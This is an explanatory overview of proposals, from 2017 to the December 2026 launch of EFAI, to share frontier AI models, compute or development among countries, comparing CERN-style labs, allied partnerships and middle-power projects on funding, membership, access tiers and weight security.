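# Proposals for Internationally Shared Access to Frontier AI

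## What can be shared, and why access is scarce

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build these models, and everyone else uses them on terms that the companies and their governments set. Since 2017, researchers, think tanks, a UN advisory body and, most recently, a group of European governments have proposed sharing the models, or the means to build them, among many countries. Some proposals would create a joint laboratory or a fund for poorer countries. The most drastic would move all development of advanced AI to one international body.

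Proposals for sharing access to frontier AI have different motives. In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body worries mainly about fairness, because the benefits of AI could stay with a handful of states, companies and individuals. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) write on behalf of middle powers, states with AI talent and money but no frontier developer to match those of the United States or China. They argue that such a state must either buy foreign systems and depend on a seller who can copy its data or cut it off, or hold back and fall behind in productivity and defence. The dilemma is probably less stark in practice, since a country can buy from several sellers and keep a freely available model in reserve, but neither hedge guarantees it a place at the frontier.

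### Five things a country might receive

Building a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, supplied mostly by specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Engineers first choose a design and a body of data. They then train the model, which uses more compute than any other stage of development. During training, the chips process the data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Developers then improve the model, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a particular purpose, and run as many copies as they like.

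Abecassis and colleagues point out that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or a hundred do, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. This is the economic case for pooling, and it also explains why "access to AI" can mean very different things depending on the stage at which a country gets involved. For example, a university in a country without a frontier developer might want to use AI in vaccine research, to choose which part of a virus a vaccine should show to the immune system and to plan the experiments that test that choice.

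The most modest offer is money and staff training. The university hires a data engineer, sends its immunologists on a course and pays for subscriptions at the market price. The donor decides what the grant covers and whether to renew it, but does not control any model. This support is still valuable. The UN AI Advisory Body held that a country needs people who understand what AI can and cannot do, whether it buys, borrows or builds the technology.

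If the university is given compute, such as a yearly allotment of time on a shared cluster of chips, it can train its own model. This will not be a frontier model, but it might do the job well. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised systems have done impressive work in some fields with far less compute. The cluster's owner can meter each user's compute, set conditions and end the allotment. If the supplier ships the chips to the campus instead, it gives up most of that control on delivery.

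The scientists can also use a model through a service. They send their questions over the internet to a frontier model running on the provider's machines, and can start the same day without buying any chips. The provider keeps control of nearly everything else. It sets the price and decides which requests the model will refuse. It can also store what the scientists send, and replace or withdraw the model partway through their project.

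A university that holds the model's weights is in a much stronger position, because it can run the model on its own machines, keep patient records and unpublished results on site, and fine-tune the model on its own measurements. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, puts everyone in this position at once. The provider can restrict use through a licence (Meta's licence for its Llama models bars most military use, for example) but has no practical way to recall a copy. However, running a large model takes compute, so weights alone are of little use to a university without chips. Open-weight models also trail the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. In late 2025 Abecassis and colleagues put the gap at about three months for certain capabilities and at more than six months in general.

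A vote over what a shared project builds won't help the vaccine team this year, but it could change the next model. Delegates might press for training data on diseases that rich countries rarely see, or for free use by public universities. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that frontier development may not focus on global needs. A customer who only buys the finished product can do little about that. In a shared project, whoever commands a majority on the governing board has control. Few countries have had much practice in such a role. The UN AI Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

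### Why the frontier is hard to reach

Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. But frontier models remain expensive to train because the leading developers keep spending more to advance the frontier.

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, Nvidia's leading AI chip sold for $5,700 at its release in 2016, and its 2022 successor sold for $34,000. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips. At the 2022 price, 100,000 of them cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Abecassis and colleagues projected that in 2026 the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion and the leading cluster $5.7 billion. Even buyers with enough money have to wait for chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that annual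 capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, and its *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that demand for chips continues to exceed supply.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported from the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18% of the world total, but many of those chips are less powerful.

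China is a distant second to the United States in AI hardware, so the usual picture of two AI powers needs some correction. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is still a clear second in models. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable AI models, finds that the United States and China together account for nearly all the estimated compute used in frontier training.

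AI compute is even more concentrated when counted by owner instead of by location, since a chip in Finland may belong to Microsoft. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which also shows that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from large cloud companies. Older data on large AI clusters, used by Abecassis and colleagues in 2025, put the European Union's share at 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body reported that none of the 100 largest clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country.

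Governments can deliberately add to this scarcity by restricting chips, which are physical goods that customs officers can stop. Almost all of the computing power behind notable models comes from a single chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict because anyone who has them can copy them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have used export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had nonetheless brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of compute). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

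Finally, some of the best models are not for sale. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a country that imports closed models gets them several months behind the frontier. They also cite reports that the most advanced closed models had already crossed national-security risk thresholds, at which developers heavily protect the weights. They expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing open-weight models as those models approach the same thresholds. The forecast suits their argument for a joint project that would make its members independent of such decisions. But a government that regards a model as a security matter seems unlikely to let a company post the weights on the internet. If the forecast holds, a country with enough money and chips might still be unable to get the most advanced models.

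### Dual-use capabilities and access under conditions

Developers and governments hold models back largely because much of what the models do well is dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Understanding how a virus evades antibodies helps a vaccine designer choose a target, but it would also help someone who wanted a virus that vaccines do not stop. A model that scans a program for flaws can help an engineer repair them or an intruder break in. Ho and colleagues gave code scanning as an example in 2023, along with AI for drug discovery that can also come up with dangerous chemicals. A filter that looks only at the topic handles such cases badly, because the vaccine designer and the attacker may type the same question and the filter does not consider who is asking or why.

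Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them its weights. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can refuse requests, limit their number, log them and close the account of anyone who seems to be working towards harm. It can also tighten the rules after release if it learns of a danger its tests missed.

Under vetted access, the provider, or an agency acting for it, checks a user's identity and purpose and then opens stronger or less restricted capabilities to that user alone. The ordinary service might refuse the vaccine team's questions about how a virus evades immunity, however innocent they are. With vetted access, the model would answer the staff who need this information once the university had named them, described the project, perhaps shown its biosafety approvals, and agreed to closer logging.

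Both arrangements work only while the provider keeps the weights secret, because anyone with a copy can run the model without logging and fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. But a provider that can cut off criminals can also cut off a country, and the middle powers want to escape that dependence. Much of the disagreement between the proposals reflects whether their sponsors are more afraid of misuse or of losing access.

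### The proposals from 2017 to 2026

- 2017: Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, calls for an international AI effort on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.
- July 2023: Ho and colleagues outline a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it.
- October 2023: Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose MAGIC, a Multinational AGI Consortium with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.)
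- September 2024: the UN AI Advisory Body recommends a capacity development network and a global fund for AI.
- 2024: Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, sets out his own version of a CERN for AI.
- 2025: the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, publishes a plan for a European-led CERN for AI.
- 2025: Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies.
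- November 2025: Abecassis and colleagues propose a frontier project run by the middle powers, which they call "bridge powers".
- December 2026: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launch the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, as the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced; the joint laboratory has over €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

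Each of these plans must specify which countries get access, and which researchers, companies and agencies within them. It must also specify how to prevent misuse, whether by a member or by someone who has broken into a member's computers. Admitting a university that does vaccine research, for example, also requires deciding who checks its staff and who may expel it.

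## A joint public laboratory modelled on CERN

Since 1954, CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has let European governments share accelerators that few of them could have paid for alone. People who call for a "CERN for AI" hope governments will share chips in the same way. Their plans are quite different from one another. Miles Brundage uses the term for a project of allied countries, while the UN AI Advisory Body wrote of a "distributed CERN". Most of the plans borrow from CERN's rules, some of which suit AI much better than others.

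### Which of CERN's rules would carry over

Twelve states signed CERN's convention in 1953, and Slovenia became the twenty-fifth member in 2025. The members run the laboratory through a council in which each has one vote. Their contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays far more than Slovenia for the same vote. All existing members must approve a new one. Countries that want a smaller role can become associate members or observers. According to *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), members commit to financing the laboratory for at least seven years. That makes it easier to plan machines that take longer to build than most governments stay in office.

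Most of the scientists who use CERN's machines are employed by universities and institutes, many of them in countries that are not CERN members. These researchers propose experiments, help to build the detectors and analyse the data. Committees choose among the proposals largely on scientific merit. Politics can also restrict access, and CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

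CERN's arrangements would suit a shared cluster of AI chips fairly well. A university could apply for computing time much as a physics group applies for time on an accelerator, and a committee could rank the applications. But unlike the physicists, who leave with measurements, the AI researchers may leave with a trained model that other people can run.

CERN's convention also rules out work for military requirements and obliges the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Publishing particle physics results is safe because they don't give readers a collider, which would be hard to use to harm anyone anyway. An AI laboratory that publishes a model's weights releases the model itself, including any capabilities useful to an attacker. Publishing only its methods would be less risky, but would mainly benefit rivals with enough chips to use them.

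The military exclusion would be harder for an AI laboratory to follow than it is for CERN, which can comply by choosing its experiments. An AI laboratory can turn down defence contracts, but a model that finds software flaws for hospitals would also be useful to an army. Governments may not want the exclusion either. Petropoulos and colleagues make European security one of their laboratory's goals and list cybersecurity among its possible programmes, though they concede that defensive advances could also help attackers. A government that pays partly for security will probably want some results kept secret, which would also conflict with the duty to publish.

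### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues had already encountered the dual-use problem in 2023, when they outlined their Frontier AI Collaborative. The partnership would help underserved societies benefit from the most advanced AI and widen international access for work on safety and governance.

Ho and colleagues compared the Collaborative to Gavi, which gets vaccines to poorer countries, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, which holds reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. A country that can count on the bank has less reason to enrich uranium itself. The two precedents suggest an AI body that keeps control of a dangerous technology and distributes its benefits. Ho and colleagues reserved the CERN comparison for a separate AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to work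 on reducing the risks.

It is less clear whether the Collaborative would develop its own AI. Ho and colleagues marked distributing AI as a definite way to spread its benefits, and developing frontier AI as only a possible one. A Collaborative that bought licences from existing developers would avoid most of the cost of frontier training, but it would depend on those developers for its models, and they would probably set many of the licence terms.

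The paper raises two main doubts about the Collaborative. Because general-purpose AI is dual-use, the Collaborative might be unable to distribute good systems widely. And the societies it most wanted to help might lack the internet service, computing power and trained people to use them. If both doubts are right, the Collaborative would distribute fairly modest models along with a lot of training and equipment, which might still be worth doing but would fall far short of sharing frontier AI.

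"International Institutions for Advanced AI" warns that the AI Safety Project it describes might not get enough access to companies' models, and that moving safety researchers out of the frontier laboratories might do more harm than good. A public laboratory that trained its own frontier models would not need access to companies' models, but it would compete with companies even harder for staff.

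### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

Petropoulos and colleagues designed such a laboratory for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, after Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a CERN for AI. The laboratory's mission would be to develop general-purpose AI that people can trust. It should help Europe's economy and security from its first day and have the foundations to advance the frontier later, but it wouldn't have to lead the world from the start.

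The laboratory's proponents estimate that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU already funds shared computing centres called AI Factories, but it limits the computing investment in each to €400 million. In early 2025 that was enough to buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. The proposed €25 billion is over four times the cost that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading cluster of 2026, so on paper the laboratory could afford frontier hardware. But its average annual budget would be only about 1% of the nearly $1 trillion that Epoch AI estimates the world now spends on AI infrastructure each year.

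The EU, the member countries and selected companies would provide most of the money up front. The laboratory could later earn some income by licensing models and renting out spare computing time. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that AI chips last about four years on average, so the members would soon have to spend heavily again to replace them.

The blueprint departs from CERN in its legal form. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation, and Petropoulos and colleagues think a new one would take too long to set up. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body in which public and private partners fund research together. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking behind Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it has struggled to hire, and the European Court of Auditors found that it recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36. Petropoulos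 and colleagues blame this partly on hiring restrictions that EuroHPC chose for itself, and want the AI laboratory to pay competitive salaries.

For the research, they borrow from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives programme directors money and unusual freedom to pursue one ambitious goal. A would-be director would spend three months refining a proposal with a panel of independent experts. The laboratory's leaders would then decide whether to accept it and, if so, assign it to a lower or upper security tier. A programme would last five to seven years. At least a quarter of all spending on computing and staff would go to fundamental work, such as finding out how models reach their answers or building models with provable limits on what they can output. The authors expect many programmes to fail and would be content if about one in ten met its goal.

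A programme's security tier largely determines who can take part. In the lower tier, a director would usually work through universities and companies across Europe, using several computing sites. Programmes with dangerous dual-use potential would go into the upper tier, where in-house teams would work at a secure central facility with very little outside collaboration. Partners' access to the laboratory would depend on their trustworthiness and security clearance. CERN has no close equivalent to this tiered system, which is the proposal's main response to the conflict between open science and dual-use research.

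The division depends on guessing early which programmes will turn out to be dangerous. A project on more reliable reasoning might look harmless when it starts but three years later produce a model that is very good at planning an attack. By then, partners in a dozen universities would know its methods. The proposed Responsible Governance Plan would partly address this by setting triggers in advance for stricter vetting, wider use of security clearances and more centralised work. If models keep improving, at least the most important parts of such a laboratory would probably come to resemble a weapons laboratory more than CERN.

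### Who would govern it and who could join

Under the blueprint, a Member Representative Board would hold ultimate control. Each country would nominate one political representative, whom the board would have to approve by a supermajority, and the Commission might have a seat to break ties. Unlike at CERN, votes would partly reflect how much each country had invested. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions on scaling up or releasing models. It would stay out of daily management to reduce the risk that governments steer money to their own industries. Companies could serve only as advisers.

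Two boards of independent experts would keep the politicians informed:

- The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose, publish part of what it found and draft the Responsible Governance Plan.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which programmes to expand and which models to release. It would also write a Safety and Security Framework with the laboratory's leaders, setting out the safeguards that apply once a model passes a given level of capability.

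The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety framework, share responsibility for enforcing it day to day, and then audit the laboratory's compliance. It would therefore partly be checking its own work, and using an outside auditor would be an easy improvement.

The founding members would be the EU, the rest of the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Petropoulos and colleagues chose the last three because they have strong AI research, can contribute money and already take part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Later applicants could become full or partial members. Full members would pay much more and get votes and access to upper-tier models. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive work, such as basic research or products that run in the cloud. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that admission criteria might include democracy,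 human rights and the rule of law, with a higher standard for full members.

Under the proposal, an existing member would sponsor each applicant and serve as its main contact. Admission would then go to a vote, and decisions about expansion might need a supermajority of the founders as well as of all full members. The founders could therefore block newcomers indefinitely, even after later members had paid in for years. The proposal presents this as a way to protect the laboratory's mission. A country such as Brazil or India might reasonably see a European-controlled institution in which later members pay for access but have less say than the founders.

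The laboratory could refuse even a company from a member country if it had close ties to a distrusted government or was on a European sanctions list. It could also admit a university or company from a non-member country to a particular programme under strict security rules. A member that broke the rules could lose its vote or its access to sensitive technology, and the other members could expel it for a serious breach, such as passing on technology without permission.

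### Who could use its models

Petropoulos and colleagues propose to share the most advanced models in three ways, depending on how dangerous each model is. They adapted the scheme from work on open-weight models by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

| Danger if the weights were public | What the laboratory shares | Who could use the model | Control after release |
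|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The weights, for anyone to download | Anyone, with small firms and start-ups expected to gain most | Almost none |
| Too high | The weights, under a secure licence | Qualified firms that help to fund programmes, and the customers of those firms | The licence terms and each firm's own security |
| Extreme | Answers from a model on the laboratory's machines | Businesses and consumers, through the laboratory's own service | The laboratory can refuse requests or close accounts |

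The Scaling and Deployment Board would propose how to release an important model, and the member governments, through the Member Representative Board, would approve or reject the proposal. The safety framework, which the Member Representative Board would also have to approve, would set the thresholds between the three levels. Nobody has written that framework yet, so the blueprint explains how the laboratory would decide but gives little idea of which models would fall into each level.

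Under the proposal, the laboratory would start by publishing most of its models and become more restrictive as capabilities grew. That was reasonable for a newcomer in early 2025. But if the reports that Abecassis and colleagues cite are right, the best closed models have since crossed national-security risk thresholds, and a laboratory that caught up with them now would have to offer its own best models only through a service from the start. It could still publish older or smaller ones.

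Licensing looks like the weakest of the three arrangements. The laboratory would license models it considers too dangerous to publish, yet this would put copies of the weights on the computers of several companies, and a thief would need to break into only one. Expelling a country wouldn't retrieve the weights from a company there. The scheme also limits licences to paying firms, so a university that wanted to run such a model on its own machines, perhaps to keep patient records on site, would have no obvious route except joining a research programme or finding a commercial partner.

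Petropoulos and colleagues also do not make clear whether partial members could use the laboratory's most dangerous models. Partial members may use cloud-run products but not upper-tier models, and the laboratory would offer its most dangerous models only through the cloud. If partial members could use them, they would get much of what full members had paid billions for in return for a modest fee. If they could not, partial membership might be worth little more than access to research the laboratory would publish anyway.

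### One centre, and the place of Switzerland

In 2026 Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two computer scientists who helped found CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories, argued for a single pan-European centre. European research policy usually spreads work across countries because each government wants a share of the money and jobs. But there are good technical reasons to concentrate AI research. A large model is easier to train on chips at one site than on the same number spread across ten countries, and one site is easier to guard. Researchers who could earn far more in California may also want to work at the same site as colleagues of their own standard.

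The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint is a compromise on this point. It would put sensitive work and the largest team in a central facility, while its open programmes would spread money and computing sites around the members. Petropoulos and colleagues say openly that this helps politically, because more countries get something on their own soil. However, the central team can't easily use chips at regional sites for its largest training run.

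A centre built by the EU might also exclude Switzerland, which hosts CERN and has some of Europe's strongest AI research. After Switzerland broke off talks on a broader treaty with the EU in 2021, the EU kept it out of full participation in Horizon Europe for several years, although Swiss universities had done nothing to cause the dispute. Petropoulos and colleagues would avoid this by making Switzerland a founding member with a vote, and they prefer a Joint Undertaking partly because it can include countries outside the EU. But if Swiss membership depended on association with an EU programme, a future dispute over trade or migration could still threaten it.

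### The European Future AI Initiative

European governments have founded something much smaller. Seven of them launched EFAI with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. All seven are EU members, so Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Canada are not among the founders.

The motive is partly fear of losing access to foreign technology. At the same Paris meeting, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. EFAI was one of several responses. Eight large companies also announced their own projects, including a plan by the French AI developer Mistral and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML to build computing capacity in Europe. This may discourage supporters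 of a single pan-European centre, because some of the continent's scarce chips and engineers will go to other projects.

The founders describe EFAI as an open, non-profit research laboratory, in the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Of the more than €1 billion in initial funding, private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, and AMD, an American chip designer. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one such chip running for an hour.)

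The initial funding is roughly a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a CERN for AI would need for its first three years. The computing time is more substantial but still modest. The 100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year, and OpenAI was building clusters nearly nine times that size at the start of 2025. This comparison is rough, because a new chip can do as much work in an hour as an old one does in several. EFAI will also find it hard to use all the hours for one model if they come from national supercomputers in different countries.

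EFAI may not need to match the largest clusters, because its founders have a somewhat different aim. The Élysée presents its work as going "beyond large language models", the systems behind today's chatbots. It would take on research that pays off too slowly for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than a university can provide. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the early priorities of a planned non-profit laboratory that appears to be the same project. They include AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, AI for robots and other physical machines, and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change. Telecompaper, however, describes a laboratory for frontier AI models. The two descriptions are compatible only if one of the new approaches works well enough to compete with far larger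 conventional models.

Open science is a sensible policy for EFAI. Its first models will probably trail the frontier, so publishing them should add little to what attackers can already get. Openness is harder to reconcile with the founders' hope of making Europe more independent. If EFAI discovers a better way to train AI agents and publishes it, American and Chinese companies with many times its computing power could be the first to use it at scale. European start-ups would also benefit, including the new generation the founders want EFAI to produce, but they would have no head start.

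EFAI's founders plan to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), rather than in the legal form that Petropoulos and colleagues recommended. The EU created this type of body in 2022 for digital projects shared by at least three member states. The consortium did not yet exist in law when the leaders announced EFAI, and the Commission has promised to speed up the approvals. The consortium's statutes will have to settle much of what the launch left open. Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, already sits on the advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

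EFAI does not yet seem to have published its rules on access and security, including terms for countries that want to join later, inside or outside the EU, and a procedure for universities to apply for some of the 100 million GPU-hours. It is unclear whether the companies that supply most of the initial money will get votes, early access to results or neither. "Open science" might mean that EFAI will publish its models' weights, or only papers about them.

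EFAI apparently has no published policy on vetting staff, protecting weights or withholding a model that proves dangerous, and no equivalent of CERN's exclusion of military work. These omissions are understandable in a laboratory only days old, but it should open in the second quarter of 2027. A security policy adopted after the first weights are online can't apply to them, and some of the rules will be harder to change once companies have paid and researchers have started work.

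## A frontier project run by a coalition of allies or middle powers

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (dated 2024, released 2025), Haydn Belfield argues for limiting a joint frontier AI project to allies. Geopolitical rivals have cooperated for decades at CERN and on the International Space Station, but he considers frontier AI a poor candidate for such cooperation because it has far more military value and spies have far more reason to steal it. Miles Brundage, William MacAskill, and Abecassis and colleagues have also designed frontier projects for a restricted group of countries, though they disagree about which countries belong in the group and how long it should stay closed.

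### Brundage's pooled civilian project

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes merging the AI efforts of many countries and companies into one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher now each help only one developer, which may not be the one with the most capable model. A merged project could use both. If it were also far ahead of others, it could slow down when a safety problem came up, which a company with close rivals can't easily do.

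The work would come in four overlapping steps:

1. Build chips and data centres so secure that even a hostile state could not steal the weights.
2. Work together on safety research, and agree on a plan for training much stronger models.
3. Pool computing power, engineers and trade secrets to train those models.
4. Distribute the benefits around the world, largely through weaker versions of the models.

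Brundage puts security first because a project that pooled everyone's secrets on today's computers would probably lose them to a thief.

He wants the United States to join the project early, and ideally to lead it. The other Five Eyes countries (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States) matter for the security work, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter because they supply parts of the chip industry. He also wants some kind of partnership with the EU. He thinks China shouldn't be brought in too late, given its strength in AI and Taiwan's role in making chips. He hopes every country will eventually take part.

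Brundage sets no formal admission test. Each early member has intelligence ties to the United States, a place in the chip supply chain or a large economy. A country with none of these would have to wait, though it might get observer status in the meantime.

Companies are harder to bring in than countries, since none wants to be the first to share with a competitor. Brundage suggests that one company start by committing 1% of its compute. If a rival matches it, the first would go up to 3%, and so on, so that no single step is a great risk. Companies could also sign pledges that take effect only once enough others have signed. He thinks some would join to avoid heavier regulation or nationalisation, and that chip makers might gain sales that export controls now block. Governments would probably have to grant special permission under competition law.

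He leaves open who would own and sell the results, and says he ran out of energy after 10,000 words. The gap is important because a company with a profitable model is unlikely to pool it before knowing what it will get in return.

Brundage is more specific about how the rest of the world would benefit. The project could use its best model on shared problems, such as diseases, and publish the answers. It could let outsiders, such as a university in a non-member country, use that model remotely in limited amounts and weaker models more freely. It could also install weaker models in secure data centres abroad, or publish their weights. However, most of this would happen in the fourth step, after the project had built AI that outperforms any human organisation at well-specified computer work. Until then, outsiders would get only published research and a few commercial spin-offs.

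Individual scientists might get access sooner. Brundage wants researchers from around the world to study the internal workings of the most capable models, either on site or through a specially designed connection that does not release the weights. He does not say who would vet the researchers.

His safeguards are mostly meant to prevent theft and abuse by insiders. Nobody should be able to remove the weights without a visible series of decisions involving many people. Different teams might hold different training secrets, so one leaker could not take them all, and America's National Security Agency might regularly attack the defences to test them. He is less sure what to do about users. He concedes that people could fine-tune the distributed models for harm, and that the project might have to require filters and monitoring wherever the models run, but he worries that this would be paternalistic.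 He is also undecided about military work and considers allowing some defensive projects.

### Belfield's allied public-private partnership

Belfield would restrict membership more strictly, to the United States and allied liberal democracies such as the United Kingdom, the EU countries, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would be partners. A member might also have to sign a separate agreement controlling the sale of advanced chips. Belfield would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable.

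He compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and its allies join in three tiers. Allies in higher tiers pay more and get more of the technology, more chances to win contracts and earlier deliveries. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The partnership would go through five phases:

- **Agreement:** the members settle the funding, partners and site. They order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since other buyers will already have taken the current one.
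- **Pilot:** the partnership builds a cluster, probably in the United States, and trains a frontier model with thorough testing before, during and after the run. Members and partners get access to it.
- **Growth:** if the pilot works, the members decide whether to buy the next generation of chips and train again. On the trends of 2024, this decision would come up every one to two years, so nobody has to commit the full cost at the start.
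- **Consolidation:** private and national frontier projects move into the partnership. Chip makers sell it their newest products first, or exclusively, for a time. Companies outside could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's.
- **Agreements with adversaries:** the partnership shares some evidence about its training runs with countries such as China, to reassure them that it is not preparing a surprise attack.

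Belfield ranks this plan against a purely private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety. It comes second to the American project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and several depend on many governments restraining one another. Yet he expects the United States to make the decisions and only consult its allies, who could object or leave. An ally that relied on the partnership's models would find it hard to leave, so the restraint is probably weaker than his rankings imply.

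### A central service or licensed copies

Belfield offers two ways to give members access to the trained model. People in every member country could use it through a central service, while the weights stay on the partnership's machines. Alternatively, the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would fine-tune the model for local purposes and run its own service.

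As with the licences in the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, every extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target. If, for illustration, each site had a 2% chance of theft in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In reality, some sites would be less secure than others, and a competent thief would choose one of those.

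Belfield compares the licensed bodies to nuclear power stations that receive low-enriched uranium from a central plant. International inspectors, from an agency he proposes separately, would check that nobody copied the model or fine-tuned it to be dangerous. The comparison makes AI look easier to control than it is. An inspector can detect stolen uranium by measuring the shortfall, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Low-enriched uranium also needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, while a thief with the weights can start removing the model's safeguards at once.

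A central service also makes misuse by customers easier to catch. Its operator could notice a group spreading suspicious questions across accounts in four countries, whereas four licensed bodies would each see only part of the pattern unless they shared their logs. A licensed body might also misuse its copy of the model. But a central operator could read queries from allied ministries and companies, and the US government could cut off an ally during a trade dispute. Local copies would largely avoid both problems and may respond faster. One compromise would be to serve the newest model centrally and license copies of older ones once defences against their capabilities had improved.

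The security requirements would burden researchers most. RAND, an American research institute, describes five levels of protection for model weights, and Belfield wants a level that can withstand attacks by states. He wrote that in 2024 no company had reached even the third. At comparable government sites, employees may need to be citizens and have no close family in a hostile country. They may have to disclose their finances and drug use, and work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects such rules to make hiring harder and research slower. An Iranian-born scientist in Toronto might be able to use the finished model but would have little chance of working on it.

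Vetting by an ally can also fail. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship.

### Forethought's project and the Intelsat precedent

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher MacAskill drafts a plain-English treaty for a project led by the United States and a few other democracies, with formal votes for the allies. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. Taiwan is even more important to the industry, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Other countries, including China, and Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei", could buy a stake later if they followed the rules, though the existing members could still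 reject an applicant willing to pay and comply.

Members would stop training models with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved. That is about 50 times Belfield's estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Each member's votes would depend on its share of the equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
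| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Non-members in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later members, buying in stages | 23% | Countries only |

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) centers its plan on giving allies real influence over a small number of decisions and keeping them out of the rest. The United States could decide most matters alone, but major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

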